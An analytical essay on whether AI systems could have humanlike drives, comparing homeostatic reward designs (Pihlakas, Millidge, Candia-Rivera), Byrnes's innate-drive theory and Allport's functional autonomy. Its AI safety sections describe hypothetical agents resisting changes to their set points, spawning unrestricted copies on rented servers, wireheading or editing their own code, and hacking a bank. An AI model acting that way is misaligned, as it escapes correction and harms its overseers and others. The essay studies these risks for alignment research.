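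### What a fragile robot might still lack

Heylighen thinks even a robot body would lack something essential. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts using food, oxygen or sunlight, and it dies if the process stops. Because this risk is constant, evolution has given organisms many partly independent ways of telling good conditions from bad, including taste, pain, hormones and immune reactions. A robot is mostly inert material that needs its battery charged. A language model depends on electricity and cooling, but the data centre's staff and hardware maintain them, and the model's decisions don't take them into account. Heylighen concludes that current AI has acquired preferences but no inherent values.

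This explains well why animals have so many drives, but it is less clear that an animal has to be in constant danger to care. A hospital patient on a ventilator and a drip also relies on staff and hardware, and still cares about many things. Heylighen could answer that the patient's body still registers every change in its condition, and that the patient inherited drives from ancestors who had to fend for themselves. But then caring would depend on the internal signals and the evolutionary history, and an engineer might be able to copy at least the signals.

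*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) gives a different reason for thinking that copying will fail. Some researchers hope to make AI share human values by working out the brain's cost functions, the quantities it acts to keep low, and installing them in machines. Kiefer calls this "precisely half the story". Cost functions restrict what an animal does, but he thinks the impetus to do anything comes from a physical tendency towards variety, or entropy. In a living thing, small random fluctuations can build up and influence how the whole organism behaves. A digital computer has to suppress them because they would corrupt its code. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign in flaming letters, where the fire contributes nothing to the message and anything else that glowed would work as well.

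He thinks this makes simulated agents rigid. They can evaluate a proposed change to their reward function only by using their current one, whereas animals shift their set points and people sometimes work to change their own desires. Kiefer considers giving machines homeostatic objectives, and grants that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. But he thinks the problem is how digital agents relate to their hardware, which a better objective would not fix.

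It is hard to see why fluctuations in the hardware should make anything matter to an agent. Kiefer treats fire as a minimal form of life and accepts that, on his account, plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. An account this broad needs something more to distinguish hunger from burning. People also differ less from simulated agents than he suggests, since someone who takes up meditation to want less is acting on a present want. Kiefer anticipates this objection and replies that the change may go well beyond anything the person had in mind, but a program that learns can also change in this way.

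Kiefer and Damasio would also disagree about which machines to build. A soft robot with an ordinary digital controller might satisfy Damasio but would fail Kiefer's test, while a noisy analogue chip with no body might pass it.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, including how its internal parts affect one another, and not on what it is made of. They can accept that vulnerability matters to motivation and then ask how. Dehydration changes an animal's attention, weakens its movements, and makes it willing to work harder for water. If a simulated body had the same effects on a program's learning and choices, real vulnerability would seem to explain nothing more about what the program pursues.

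In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth points out that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require particular material properties. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't break down any food, but a simulation of someone doing arithmetic does the arithmetic. The disagreement is largely about whether caring is more like digestion or arithmetic. If caring means that outcomes shape what an agent learns and chooses, it is like arithmetic, because programs do learn and choose. If caring also requires that outcomes feel good or bad, the answer depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

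Software could qualify as mortal under Christov-Moore and colleagues' definitions, even if a programmer can always restore a backup. One might object that such a death is not real, but they define terminal states from the agent's own point of view and allow that outsiders may be able to restore some of its parts. They also list ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, such as tying the quality of its vision to its energy or erasing some of its memories.

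Damasio has helped build a program with something at stake. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate slightly, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. The network tested the old and new rates on its recent images and ingested the digit if the new rate gave better accuracy. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping the labels of random pairs of digits, so that what the network had learned went out of date.

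Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With a swap every hundred images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues conclude that making a learner vulnerable can help it adapt.

The experiment does not really show this, because the network was hardly vulnerable. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes in the direction the network predicts, even if it has misclassified the digit. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, it predicts that ingesting the digit will raise its learning rate, and ingesting it does raise the rate, so the network can never poison itself by mistake. It also accepts a change only after a trial run, so in effect it keeps testing a slightly different learning rate and adopts whichever works better. Man and colleagues compared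 it with fixed and randomly changing rates, but not with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate, which put nothing at stake.

The functionalist reply is also limited to simulations that reproduce all the relevant effects of vulnerability. A program that loses reward as its simulated water runs low, but sees, moves and learns as well as before, reproduces only some of the effects of dehydration. To test whether the other effects matter, a researcher could give two agents the same reward for drinking, let dehydration impair only one of them, and see whether their tradeoffs diverge.

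## The view that bounded rewards can be copied without a body

If only the shape of the reward matters, an engineer can make a program stop seeking reward once it has enough, without settling whether the program cares about anything.

Many people who hold this view worry about AI safety. They fear a program with a goal it can always pursue further, such as the imaginary "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything within reach into paperclips. People rarely pursue food or warmth this way, so these needs look like a good model for safer goals.

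### Several needs at once

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas has made perhaps the fullest case. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving an AI many goals, each with its own set point. The value of each goal follows an inverted U, rising as the agent approaches the set point and falling once it goes past. A simple version of the agent's total score is

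$$U=-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x_i^*)^2$$

where $x_i$ is how much the agent has of something, $x_i^*$ is the set point, and $w_i$ is the weight that the designer gives to that goal. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose an agent needs 10 units each of food and water, and both weights are 1. If the designer added up the units, 20 of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. Under the formula, 10 of each scores 0, while 10 of food and no water scores −100. Doubling the food lowers the score to −200, so the agent can't make up for a lack of water by eating more. Pihlakas points out that this is stricter than asking an AI not to try too hard, because the agent has a reason to avoid excess.

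With equal weights, the formula is Keramati and Gutkin's drive with the sign reversed and the exponents set to *n* = 2 and *m* = 1. With *m* at 1, a very thirsty agent will drink before it eats, but its thirst does not reduce the value of a meal. An engineer who wanted thirst to suppress appetite could raise *m*, and this view predicts that such adjustments are possible.

An agent whose needs are all met has nothing to gain from doing more. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then rests. A commenter on Pihlakas's post objected that such an agent might still build something more dangerous than itself. For example, an agent might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and stop at "good enough" only because it slightly dislikes effort. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself without that dislike, and the copy would keep working to make the paperclips very slightly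 more secure.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and says that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also says that the copy would have drawbacks for the agent. An agent with many goals would have to consider how the copy might affect its other goals, and would hold back if the copy threatened them. This answer is reasonable as long as the agent's goals cover whatever the copy might damage.

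### Enough, and never quite enough

Some goals have no natural set point. A person can eat too much, but it is less obvious that they can have too much money. Pihlakas (2025), in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, suggests that this is because people can collect resources ahead of time, whereas they have to keep meeting most of their basic needs, such as breathing.

For these open-ended goals, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, usually in the form of a logarithm. If *y* is an amount of money of at least one dollar, its value might be

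$$V=\log_{10} y$$

Every tenfold increase in money then adds 1 to the agent's score, so going from $10 to $100 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. Each further point takes more money, but more money always raises the score. The agent therefore always has some reason to want more, unlike one with only bounded goals.

When the two formulas are combined, an agent that is 3 units short of water loses 9 points, and its money would have to grow a billionfold to make up for that. If it is only 1 unit short, a tenfold increase is enough. Needs therefore act as soft limits, because the agent will accept a small shortfall in exchange for more money but will accept a large one only for an enormous gain. Pihlakas acknowledges that an agent like this could lose out to rivals that put more effort into gathering resources. Whether bounded goals limit how many resources an agent seeks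 is a separate question.

The formulas also leave out time. An agent that always attended to its largest deficit might run back and forth between food and water and spend most of its time travelling. Pihlakas says the agent needs to judge how long one need can wait while it deals with another.

### A simple controller and a complex learner

Beren Millidge reaches a similar proposal through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022), he argues that a small version of this problem arose in evolution. Eating is usually good for an animal, but an animal that always found eating rewarding would eat itself to death once it had surplus food. Animals evolved negative feedback that prevents this by making further eating less attractive and eventually unpleasant. Millidge suggests applying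 the same kind of feedback to an AI's goals.

He adds that a reward that changes with hunger is mathematically the same as a fixed reward that depends on both the food and the hunger. A changing $r(x)$ becomes a fixed $r(x,u)$, where *x* is the outside situation and *u* is the internal state. The safety comes from the feedback in both versions.

Millidge's *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023) further argues that some learning algorithms let an outside controller change their goals quickly, without retraining and with almost no resistance. Millidge's "existence proof" is that signals from the hypothalamus change what a person is trying to get several times a day. The hypothalamus is small and its control loops seem fairly simple, yet it can redirect the rest of the brain, which is vastly more complex. Insects have similar loops and no cortex, so the mechanism can't depend on sophisticated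 planning.

The usual RL methods do not let an agent adapt to a changed reward without retraining, because the trained network's values and policy suit the old reward. Millidge has proposed an algorithm that might do better by learning a separate value for each kind of reward. If something like it worked at scale, engineers could use the controller for purposes unrelated to food. For example, it could make an AI more cautious whenever the AI was unsure what people wanted.

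People do sometimes resist their drives. Millidge observes that they usually do it by tricking the loop, as when people with bulimia vomit after a meal and so get some of the relief of eating while absorbing few of the calories. He also suspects that many people would remove their loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance. This would be a form of wireheading, which means raising one's reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. This caveat is serious because people may seem to resist so little only because they lack the tools, and an AI that could edit its own code would have better tools than we do.

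One commenter was unexcited, arguing that being able to change an agent's goal is useful while someone controls the agent, but that an AI that gained autonomy would do whatever it wanted. Millidge replied that mammals are "exceptionally aligned" to their basic needs in practice. He thinks people are less reliable about morality and empathy because the hypothalamus has no built-in drives for them. If he is right, hunger is evidence that such control is possible, but we have no comparable example for the things we would most like an AI to care about.

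### Regulation without feeling

The *Interoceptive machine framework*, by Diego Candia-Rivera of the Paris Brain Institute, is a detailed design along these lines. Each internal variable, such as energy, strain on a motor or the system's own uncertainty, has a range in which the system works properly. Leaving the range has a cost, which the designer subtracts from the reward for the task:

$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c_H(v_t)$$

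Here $s_t$ is the outside situation, $a_t$ is the action, and $c_H(v_t)$ is the total penalty for the internal variables $v_t$ being out of range. λ sets how much this penalty matters compared with the task. A second part of the system predicts trouble and makes the agent more careful in advance. A third encourages the agent to explore when conditions are safe, so that it learns about itself as well as its surroundings.

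Candia-Rivera decides whether a signal is interoceptive by what it does in the system, regardless of where it comes from. His main example is an assistant that guides people with dementia through daily tasks. The variables it keeps in range include the user's confusion, which it estimates from signs such as slow or repeated answers. If it predicts that the user will become more confused, it simplifies the task or postpones it. Candia-Rivera says he is not claiming that such a system would feel anything, so Damasio could accept the design and still deny that the assistant cares.

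The design is still untested, and parts of it look doubtful. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the internal cost may prevent task success from offsetting serious internal instability. But if λ is fixed, a large enough task reward will outweigh any finite cost. Most of the protection would have to come from the framework's layer that puts stability first.

He also warns that an agent might put its internal readings ahead of the user's interests. For example, the assistant could keep confusion low by never asking the user to do anything difficult. One of his safeguards is a rule that internal signals should guide behaviour without becoming goals themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, which makes internal state a primary source of reward.

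### Who chooses the set points?

Evolution tuned the body's set points over a very long time, and animals with bad ones tended to leave fewer offspring. An AI's set points and weights come from a designer. For an open-ended goal, the designer only needs to know that more is better, but for a set point, the designer also needs to know how much is best. An agent with the wrong set point will work to undo any improvement beyond it.

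Pihlakas lists badly chosen set points among the main risks of his approach. An unreachable set point is especially bad because his formula rewards progress more when the agent is further away. Moving from 50 units short to 49 is worth 99 points, while moving from 5 short to 4 is worth only 9. An agent could therefore put a lot of effort into an impossible goal for as long as it kept making slight progress. Pihlakas says the agent would sometimes have to abandon such goals, but the formula doesn't specify when. Someone could also exploit the agent by pushing one of its variables out of range.

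The penalty also depends on how the designer divides up the variables. Suppose a policy does 10 units of harm, shared equally among ten people. Squaring the group's total harm gives a penalty of 100, but squaring each person's harm and adding the results gives 10. Pihlakas recognises this problem and suggests measuring harm at several levels, though someone still has to choose the levels and their weights, and any variable they leave out gets no protection.

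Millidge accepts that the thresholds would need much tuning and that evolution got some of them wrong, as obesity shows. He says thirst works much better, since people hardly ever harm themselves by drinking too much water. Pihlakas adds that he has used similar goals in staff-scheduling software, which has worked for 15 years. This is good evidence that the method is practical when people know what they want to measure, as they mostly do with staff schedules.

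Training can fail too. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) found that standard RL agents did about as badly as random agents on most simulated homeostasis tasks. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) found that language models sometimes began maximising a single goal.

### Would an agent protect its set points?

An agent that has made its 100 paperclips has no reason to make more, but it can have a strong reason to stop its owner from raising the set point to 200. If it judges the future by its current set point, a future with 200 paperclips has 100 too many and scores −10,000. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that almost any goal creates this problem. An AI is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

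Pihlakas thinks that homeostatic agents would be naturally corrigible. Once satisfied, they have little incentive to prevent new tasks, and if their designers build them to expect changes in their set points, they have little reason to plan far ahead. The paperclip example counts against the first point, at least for an agent that can foresee the effects of a change. The second may well work, but *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that goals concerned with at most the next step, though often corrigible, tend to perform worse. A short-sighted agent would also be bad at allostasis, which depends on looking ahead.

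Pihlakas also suggests making "be agreeable" one of the agent's goals. This could help, provided the goal is weighted heavily enough to exceed everything the agent would lose by agreeing.

In Millidge's notation, a meal changes the internal state *u*, while changing a set point changes the function $r(x,u)$ itself. Millidge could therefore not settle the matter by answering that people let their aims change at every meal. A hungry person has no reason to resist becoming full, because hunger is a drive to become full. Few parents, however, would take a drug that made them stop caring about their children. People do accept some changes to the function, for instance by taking drugs that reduce their appetite, but usually because they already want to be thinner or healthier.

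*Corrigibility Transformation* may offer a more direct solution. It proposes rewarding each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. The agent then gains nothing by resisting an update, because the reward is calculated as if the update had no effect. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models that were given it in their instructions. An engineer could try it on an agent with set points or on a paperclip maximiser, so any corrigibility it produced would not come from having bounded needs.

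## The view that bodily regulation is only one source of human drives

Pihlakas and Millidge both use needs like hunger and thirst as models for an AI's goals. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain has dozens of built-in rewards, many of them unrelated to any bodily deficit. If he is right, an engineer who copies homeostasis will reproduce only some of what makes people want things.

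### Built-in rewards

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex and makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain's volume, starts out producing nothing useful and learns during the animal's lifetime. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that evolution has encoded in the genes and, among other things, sends reward signals to the part that learns. A squirrel's cortex may learn in much the same way as ours, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while ours might reward gaining status.

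Byrnes calls each component of this built-in reward an innate drive. His term is broader than the usual "drive", because an innate drive need not involve a deficit or grow with distance from a set point. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these drives.

But the hypothalamus has no concept of justice, so it is not obvious how it could reward people for pursuing justice. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict what the hypothalamus and brainstem are about to do. For example, a crude detector in the brainstem reacts to anything that skitters like a spider, and the person feels jittery. A predictor circuit learns which thoughts accompany this reaction and can later trigger it without the detector, such as when the person hears that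 there is a spider behind them. Thoughts about a colleague could come to trigger an ancient social reward in the same way.

A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these regions contain many special-purpose circuits, but the finding does not show how many of those circuits produce rewards.

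### What a full bladder does

Byrnes agrees that feedback is an important part of motivation, but in *Re SMTM* he criticises the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold for trying to explain almost all of psychology with it. He also gives his own account of a feedback circuit, using a full bladder as the example.

1. Stretch receptors in the bladder send a signal to a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem.
2. The circuit triggers a reflex, perhaps relaxing the bladder wall.
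3. It sends a signal to the cortex, which the person feels as a need to urinate.
4. It sends a motivational signal, which makes this feeling unpleasant and its relief pleasant.
5. It captures the person's attention, so that it is hard to think about anything else.

The person then looks for a bathroom. The reflex and the search both help regulate the bladder, but the reflex is innate, while the search draws on what the person has learned about buildings. The motivational signal and the capture of attention can also conflict. Anxious people find it unpleasant to think about what might go wrong, which is a reason to stop, but their attention keeps returning to it.

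Keramati and Gutkin's reward equation covers roughly the fourth step. A program with their reward and a simulated bladder would learn to empty the bladder, but a full one would not distract the program from other work. An engineer who wanted to copy the human need more closely would have to add the distraction separately.

People sometimes avoid drinking so they will not need a bathroom later. The bladder is fine at that moment, so its circuit has no error to correct. Byrnes takes this as evidence against SlimeMoldTimeMold's proposal that feedback circuits vote directly on what to do. He thinks the circuits supply rewards, and the learning part of the brain makes plans based on the rewards it expects. Keramati and Gutkin's agent also takes future rewards into account, so this argument does not count against their theory.

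### Hunger without a clean set point

A thermostat has a comparator, which measures how far the current reading is from the set point. Byrnes thinks real brain circuits are messier. His main example is the AgRP/NPY neurons in the hypothalamus, which are active when an animal is hungry. An empty stomach releases a hormone that excites them, while a full gut and fat cells release hormones that inhibit them. When the neurons are active, the animal tolerates more pain and burns less energy to keep warm. They probably also produce the feeling of hunger and make food more rewarding, though Byrnes is less sure of the pathways.

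This is certainly feedback. The neurons combine signals about the stomach, the gut and the fat stores, but there is no obvious comparator, a place where the brain checks the total against a target. In July 2026, Byrnes added a note comparing this to settling points, like the level of a lake.

In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes adds that a neighbouring group of neurons is active when the animal is full, and that the two groups inhibit each other. Fullness therefore has its own effects, such as a stronger sex drive. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, but in their theory it does so because every unmet need weakens the rewards for all the others. If specific connections are responsible, as Byrnes thinks, hunger could suppress one drive without affecting another. Researchers could test this by checking whether some pairs of needs don't compete.

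### Pleasures that repair nothing

Byrnes quotes SlimeMoldTimeMold as saying that correcting an error causes happiness. He replies that happiness is a mood, and that what people feel when they finally reach a bathroom is pleasure. He also doubts that pleasure always comes from correcting an error. A brownie sundae might make up for a lack of sugar and fat, and a puppy's affection for a lack of friendship. But people who enjoy a beautiful view or laugh at a joke did not obviously lack views or laughter beforehand, and it is even stranger to say that someone taking heroin for the first time is correcting a lack of heroin.

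Heroin is probably the weakest of these counterexamples. Keramati and Gutkin could say that the drug makes the brain overestimate how much it helps the body, as they say of saccharin. Laughter is harder for them to explain. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, which lets young animals practise fighting and fleeing in safety. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal meets mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe. Asterisk reports that researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. Play uses energy and repairs nothing at the time. If only repair were rewarding, a well-fed young animal would have no reason to play unless it could foresee the benefits.

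Curiosity also brings benefits later, and it works in machines. Byrnes points to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that had been very hard for reinforcement learning. Programs beat it after researchers found ways to reward curiosity, and these programs had no bodily deficit to repair. Byrnes thinks a learner needs built-in curiosity mainly at the start, before it has discovered that information is useful for getting other things.

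SlimeMoldTimeMold also treat emotions as error signals, and Byrnes's best counterexample is anger. Thirsty people try to get rid of their thirst, but angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, and sad people for more reasons to be sad. A defender of their view could say that anger regulates something else, such as how badly other people treat us, and has to build up before it works. This may be true of some anger, but the defender then has to identify an error other than the anger itself.

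SlimeMoldTimeMold conclude from their theory that people who are almost never hungry, cold or lonely will become depressed because they have so few errors to correct. Keramati and Gutkin's agent similarly has nothing to gain once it is at its set point. Byrnes doubts that an easy life makes people depressed, and says that depression often follows something bad, such as a death in the family. He asks for statistics but does not offer any.

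### Can everything have a set point?

A defender of the theory could claim that people also have set points for beauty and laughter, so that anyone who enjoyed a view must have been below their set point for views. Byrnes says this makes the theory "basically tautological". If the only evidence for the deficit is that the person felt pleasure, no pleasure could count against the theory. This is especially a problem for followers of Hull, because part of his theory's appeal was that it avoided circularity.

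I would not dismiss every wide set point, however.

A defender can make the idea of a set point testable by predicting that people will want something more after going without it, want it less after having plenty, and dislike it beyond some point. A set point for views would be more plausible if people enjoyed a view more than usual after a month indoors and were put off by their tenth view of the day.

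Byrnes would want more than this. If people short of iodine came to prefer iodised salt, he would still suspect that they had learned to associate its taste with feeling better, without having an innate drive for iodine. To convince him, researchers would need to find a particular group of cells with the right inputs and outputs, and test what it does. He thinks the hunger neurons and a circuit for loneliness in rodents meet this standard.

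His own definition of pleasure, as the brain's signal that something good is happening, is open to a similar complaint. If "good" means whatever the innate circuits reward, the definition is circular until someone identifies those circuits. Its advantage is that it does not assume the circuits all work like thermostats.

Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird is correcting errors against a real target, but singing a wrong note doesn't damage its body or leave it short of anything. Examples like this support the idea that reward is often error correction, but they weaken the idea that the errors are bodily. A defender of wide set points might have to give up that second idea.

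### Approval as a drive

Byrnes has described one social drive, which he calls Approval Reward, more fully than the others. People feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The effect is stronger when the person matters more to them, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Byrnes uses this drive to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow social norms.

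Because the predictor circuits respond to thoughts, imagining someone's approval also gives a small reward. Byrnes guesses that people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks pride is sometimes this reward. For example, when someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it at once, apparently to imagine that person enjoying each paragraph.

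There is little evidence for a specific approval circuit. Some of the neurons it requires remain unidentified, and Byrnes describes his accounts of particular social instincts as speculative. In June 2026 he told readers not to bother with *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of related feelings, because he had changed his mind about so much of it.

Other researchers support the general idea. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, whom Estrada quotes in a university news article, calls pride "an internal reward" for acts that make others value us. He argues that people needed this reward in a world without hospitals or insurance. Damasio could reply that approval matters because our ancestors had vulnerable bodies, and the drive may well have evolved that way. But a person does not have to be ill or hungry to enjoy a compliment, and an engineer could copy the drive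 without reproducing how it evolved.

Byrnes also argues that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward, although their hunger is normal. If so, approval is not just a learned means of getting food and shelter. His explanation still involves the body, because he thinks the strength of the reward depends on physiological arousal, which eye contact raises and which is unusually low in sociopaths. A machine would need a substitute for arousal, though a single number might be enough.

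Some of Byrnes's examples suggest that approval satiates only weakly, if at all. Many powerful people surround themselves with flatterers even though they already get plenty of approval. The circuit he proposes also has no obvious signal that, like a full gut, would reduce the reward once a person had received enough approval. But people might seek approval all day because satiation wears off quickly, and those who become powerful may have wanted more approval to begin with.

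Praise can also lose its appeal without satiation, because it is predictable or insincere. A better test would give some people a lot of sincere praise and others none, then measure how hard each group works for praise from someone new. If the two groups worked equally hard, approval would be more like points in an Atari game than like food.

### Drives for machines

Byrnes thinks that a learner needs the right reward circuitry to have humanlike drives, but not a body, and that engineers could build some of this circuitry and leave out the rest. He expects them to include curiosity, because a learner may not get far without it. But he does not expect them to include compassion by default, since nobody knows exactly how it works and sociopaths show that intelligence does not require it.

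Engineers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. This would be easy to program, and Byrnes thinks it would work until the AI was clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank.

Byrnes is more hopeful than Millidge about what we can learn from the hypothalamus, because he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do contain drives behind morality and empathy. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, he suggests that researchers could figure out how human social instincts work, remove the ones we don't want an AI to have, such as lust for power, and install the rest.

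A body could still matter indirectly, because it affects what a learner experiences. Byrnes thinks human values need both the right instincts and the right upbringing. A wolf raised by a loving human family would not learn human values, because it lacks the instincts. An AI might have the instincts but would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, so it could learn different values even with the same rewards. Byrnes suggests it might learn partly from videos labeled to show which characters deserve admiration, but he does not know whether this would work.

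He is also unsure how well approval would work as a motive in an AI much more powerful than the people around it. Humans can avoid disapproval by finding new friends or no longer caring what their critics think, and a powerful AI might have many more ways to avoid it.

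## The view that human motives outgrow bodily needs

Byrnes traces every human desire, directly or indirectly, to an innate drive. The American psychologist Gordon Allport accepted that adult motives begin in roughly this way but thought they later stop depending on their origins.

*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a man who first went to sea to earn a living. Now a wealthy banker, he no longer needs the wages but longs for the sea more than ever. A miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding when he is rich. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even if careful work costs him money and nobody praises it. A young mother who did not want her child looks after it at first because she fears the neighbours and the law. She comes to love it through caring for it, and sticks by it even if it grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings.

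Allport called this functional autonomy, meaning that a motive persists after the need it first served has gone. He was arguing against Freud and the psychologist William McDougall, who derived all motives from a few instincts. McDougall attributed the collector's love of bric-a-brac, the philanthropist's kindness and the mother's care to a single parental instinct. Allport replied that psychologists' lists of basic motives differ widely, and that none of them accounts for the variety of things people want. He also argued that a motive must be active in the present to move anyone. An adult purpose may have grown out of an infant need, but he thought the link between them was then "historical, not functional", just as modern Athens grew out of the ancient city without depending on it for energy.

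The point about time is correct but settles little, because McDougall could say that the parental instinct is also at work now. Allport needed cases in which every older motive had disappeared, but his everyday examples, such as the banker who may just miss his shipmates, rarely show that.

McDougall objected that if practice turns a means into an end, walking and getting dressed ought to be among our strongest motives. Allport conceded the point and revised his principle to say that a skill supplies its own motive only until it is mastered. People learning to drive are keen to drive, but once they are experienced they mostly drive to get somewhere. Science, art and religion continue to motivate people because nobody ever finishes them. The revised principle fits the scientist well but fits the former sailor less well, since he had presumably mastered his job before he left it.

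### Four mechanisms under one name

Allport's evidence also includes babies who keep throwing their spoons on the floor, people who cannot forget an unfinished task, nervous tics, and genius. These probably do not all have the same cause. At least four mechanisms could make a motive outlast its need, and any of them could explain why a miser who began saving when he was poor keeps saving after he no longer needs to.

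- Coins may have borrowed value from the food they used to buy. If so, they should lose their appeal once they stop leading to anything good, and perhaps as soon as he is no longer hungry.
- Saving may be a habit, which in psychology means a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. He would go on dropping coins into the jar by the door, but if he moved house he might stop, and he would not miss it.
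- He may enjoy counting and stacking coins for its own sake. Getting rich would make no difference to this, though he might get bored.
- He may have adopted the goal of dying a millionaire. Getting rich would not remove the goal until he reached it, and if coins became worthless he would switch to gold.

### Spoiling the reward

The usual test for a habit is to make the reward less desirable and see whether the animal still works for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then either let them eat pellets until they are full or make them sick after eating pellets. They then return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. Rats press less for the devalued food after moderate training,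 but keep pressing after long training.

Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, damaged one of two neighbouring brain regions, the prelimbic or the infralimbic. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored the food's value even after brief training, while those with infralimbic damage took it into account even after long training. This suggests that a well-trained rat can still act on the food's value, but habit overrides this ability. Allport thought people changed more than this, abandoning their earlier purposes.

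Allport was more interested in what happens when the need goes away. He cites a 1917 experiment in which rats learned a habit while hungry and often still performed it when they were full. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) suggests an explanation that does not require a new motive. Rats in this study learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry. When they were no longer hungry, they pressed just as much, unless they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and the test. It seems that a rat has to find out that the pellets are worth less when it is not hungry.

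With longer training, this experience no longer reduced the pressing. A second study traced the change to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to how much they had practised pressing. In a third study, overtrained rats that ate more pellets while not hungry did press less. At least some of what looked like autonomy was therefore an outdated estimate of the food's value. A rich miser could be making a similar mistake if he has never tried spending freely.

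Borrowed value seems even less likely to last. Allport acknowledged that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows, although he thought a single bereavement or accident could leave a lifelong phobia. Longer training can also tie a cue more closely to the need. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* describes rats that approached a lever signalling food instead of going to the food cup. They responded less at the lever when the food had lost its value, but only after extended training. The statistical evidence was borderline, but a habit would have produced the opposite change.

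### Trying to give people habits

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that 31 people had behaved like the rats. They learned to press keys for two snacks, over either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether longer training produces habits in people. The last two closely copied Tricomi's.

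| What lost its value | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| A snack (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
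| A snack (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In all five experiments, people responded less for whatever had lost its value. In the first, for example, the researchers disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, while responses to the other signal fell by only 2%. People still made some pointless responses in every experiment, particularly for the snacks, but longer training did not reliably increase them.

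Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. We would expect a habit to depend on its usual setting in this way, so habit is a poor explanation for a banker who longs for the sea while sitting in his office.

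Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of training. They suggested that most people had already formed a habit on the first day, so further training could add nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought that many of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full may press for crisps to eat later. They therefore replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for real money, and after training told people that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed it little, and they included 24 of the 55 students trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 trained for three. These 36 tended to rate the devalued treasure as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions.

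That is hard to reconcile with habits that form on the first day and grow with practice. It also suggests that researchers should check whether a particular person has stopped wanting a reward before concluding that the motive has survived the reward's loss. Allport's examples don't include this check.

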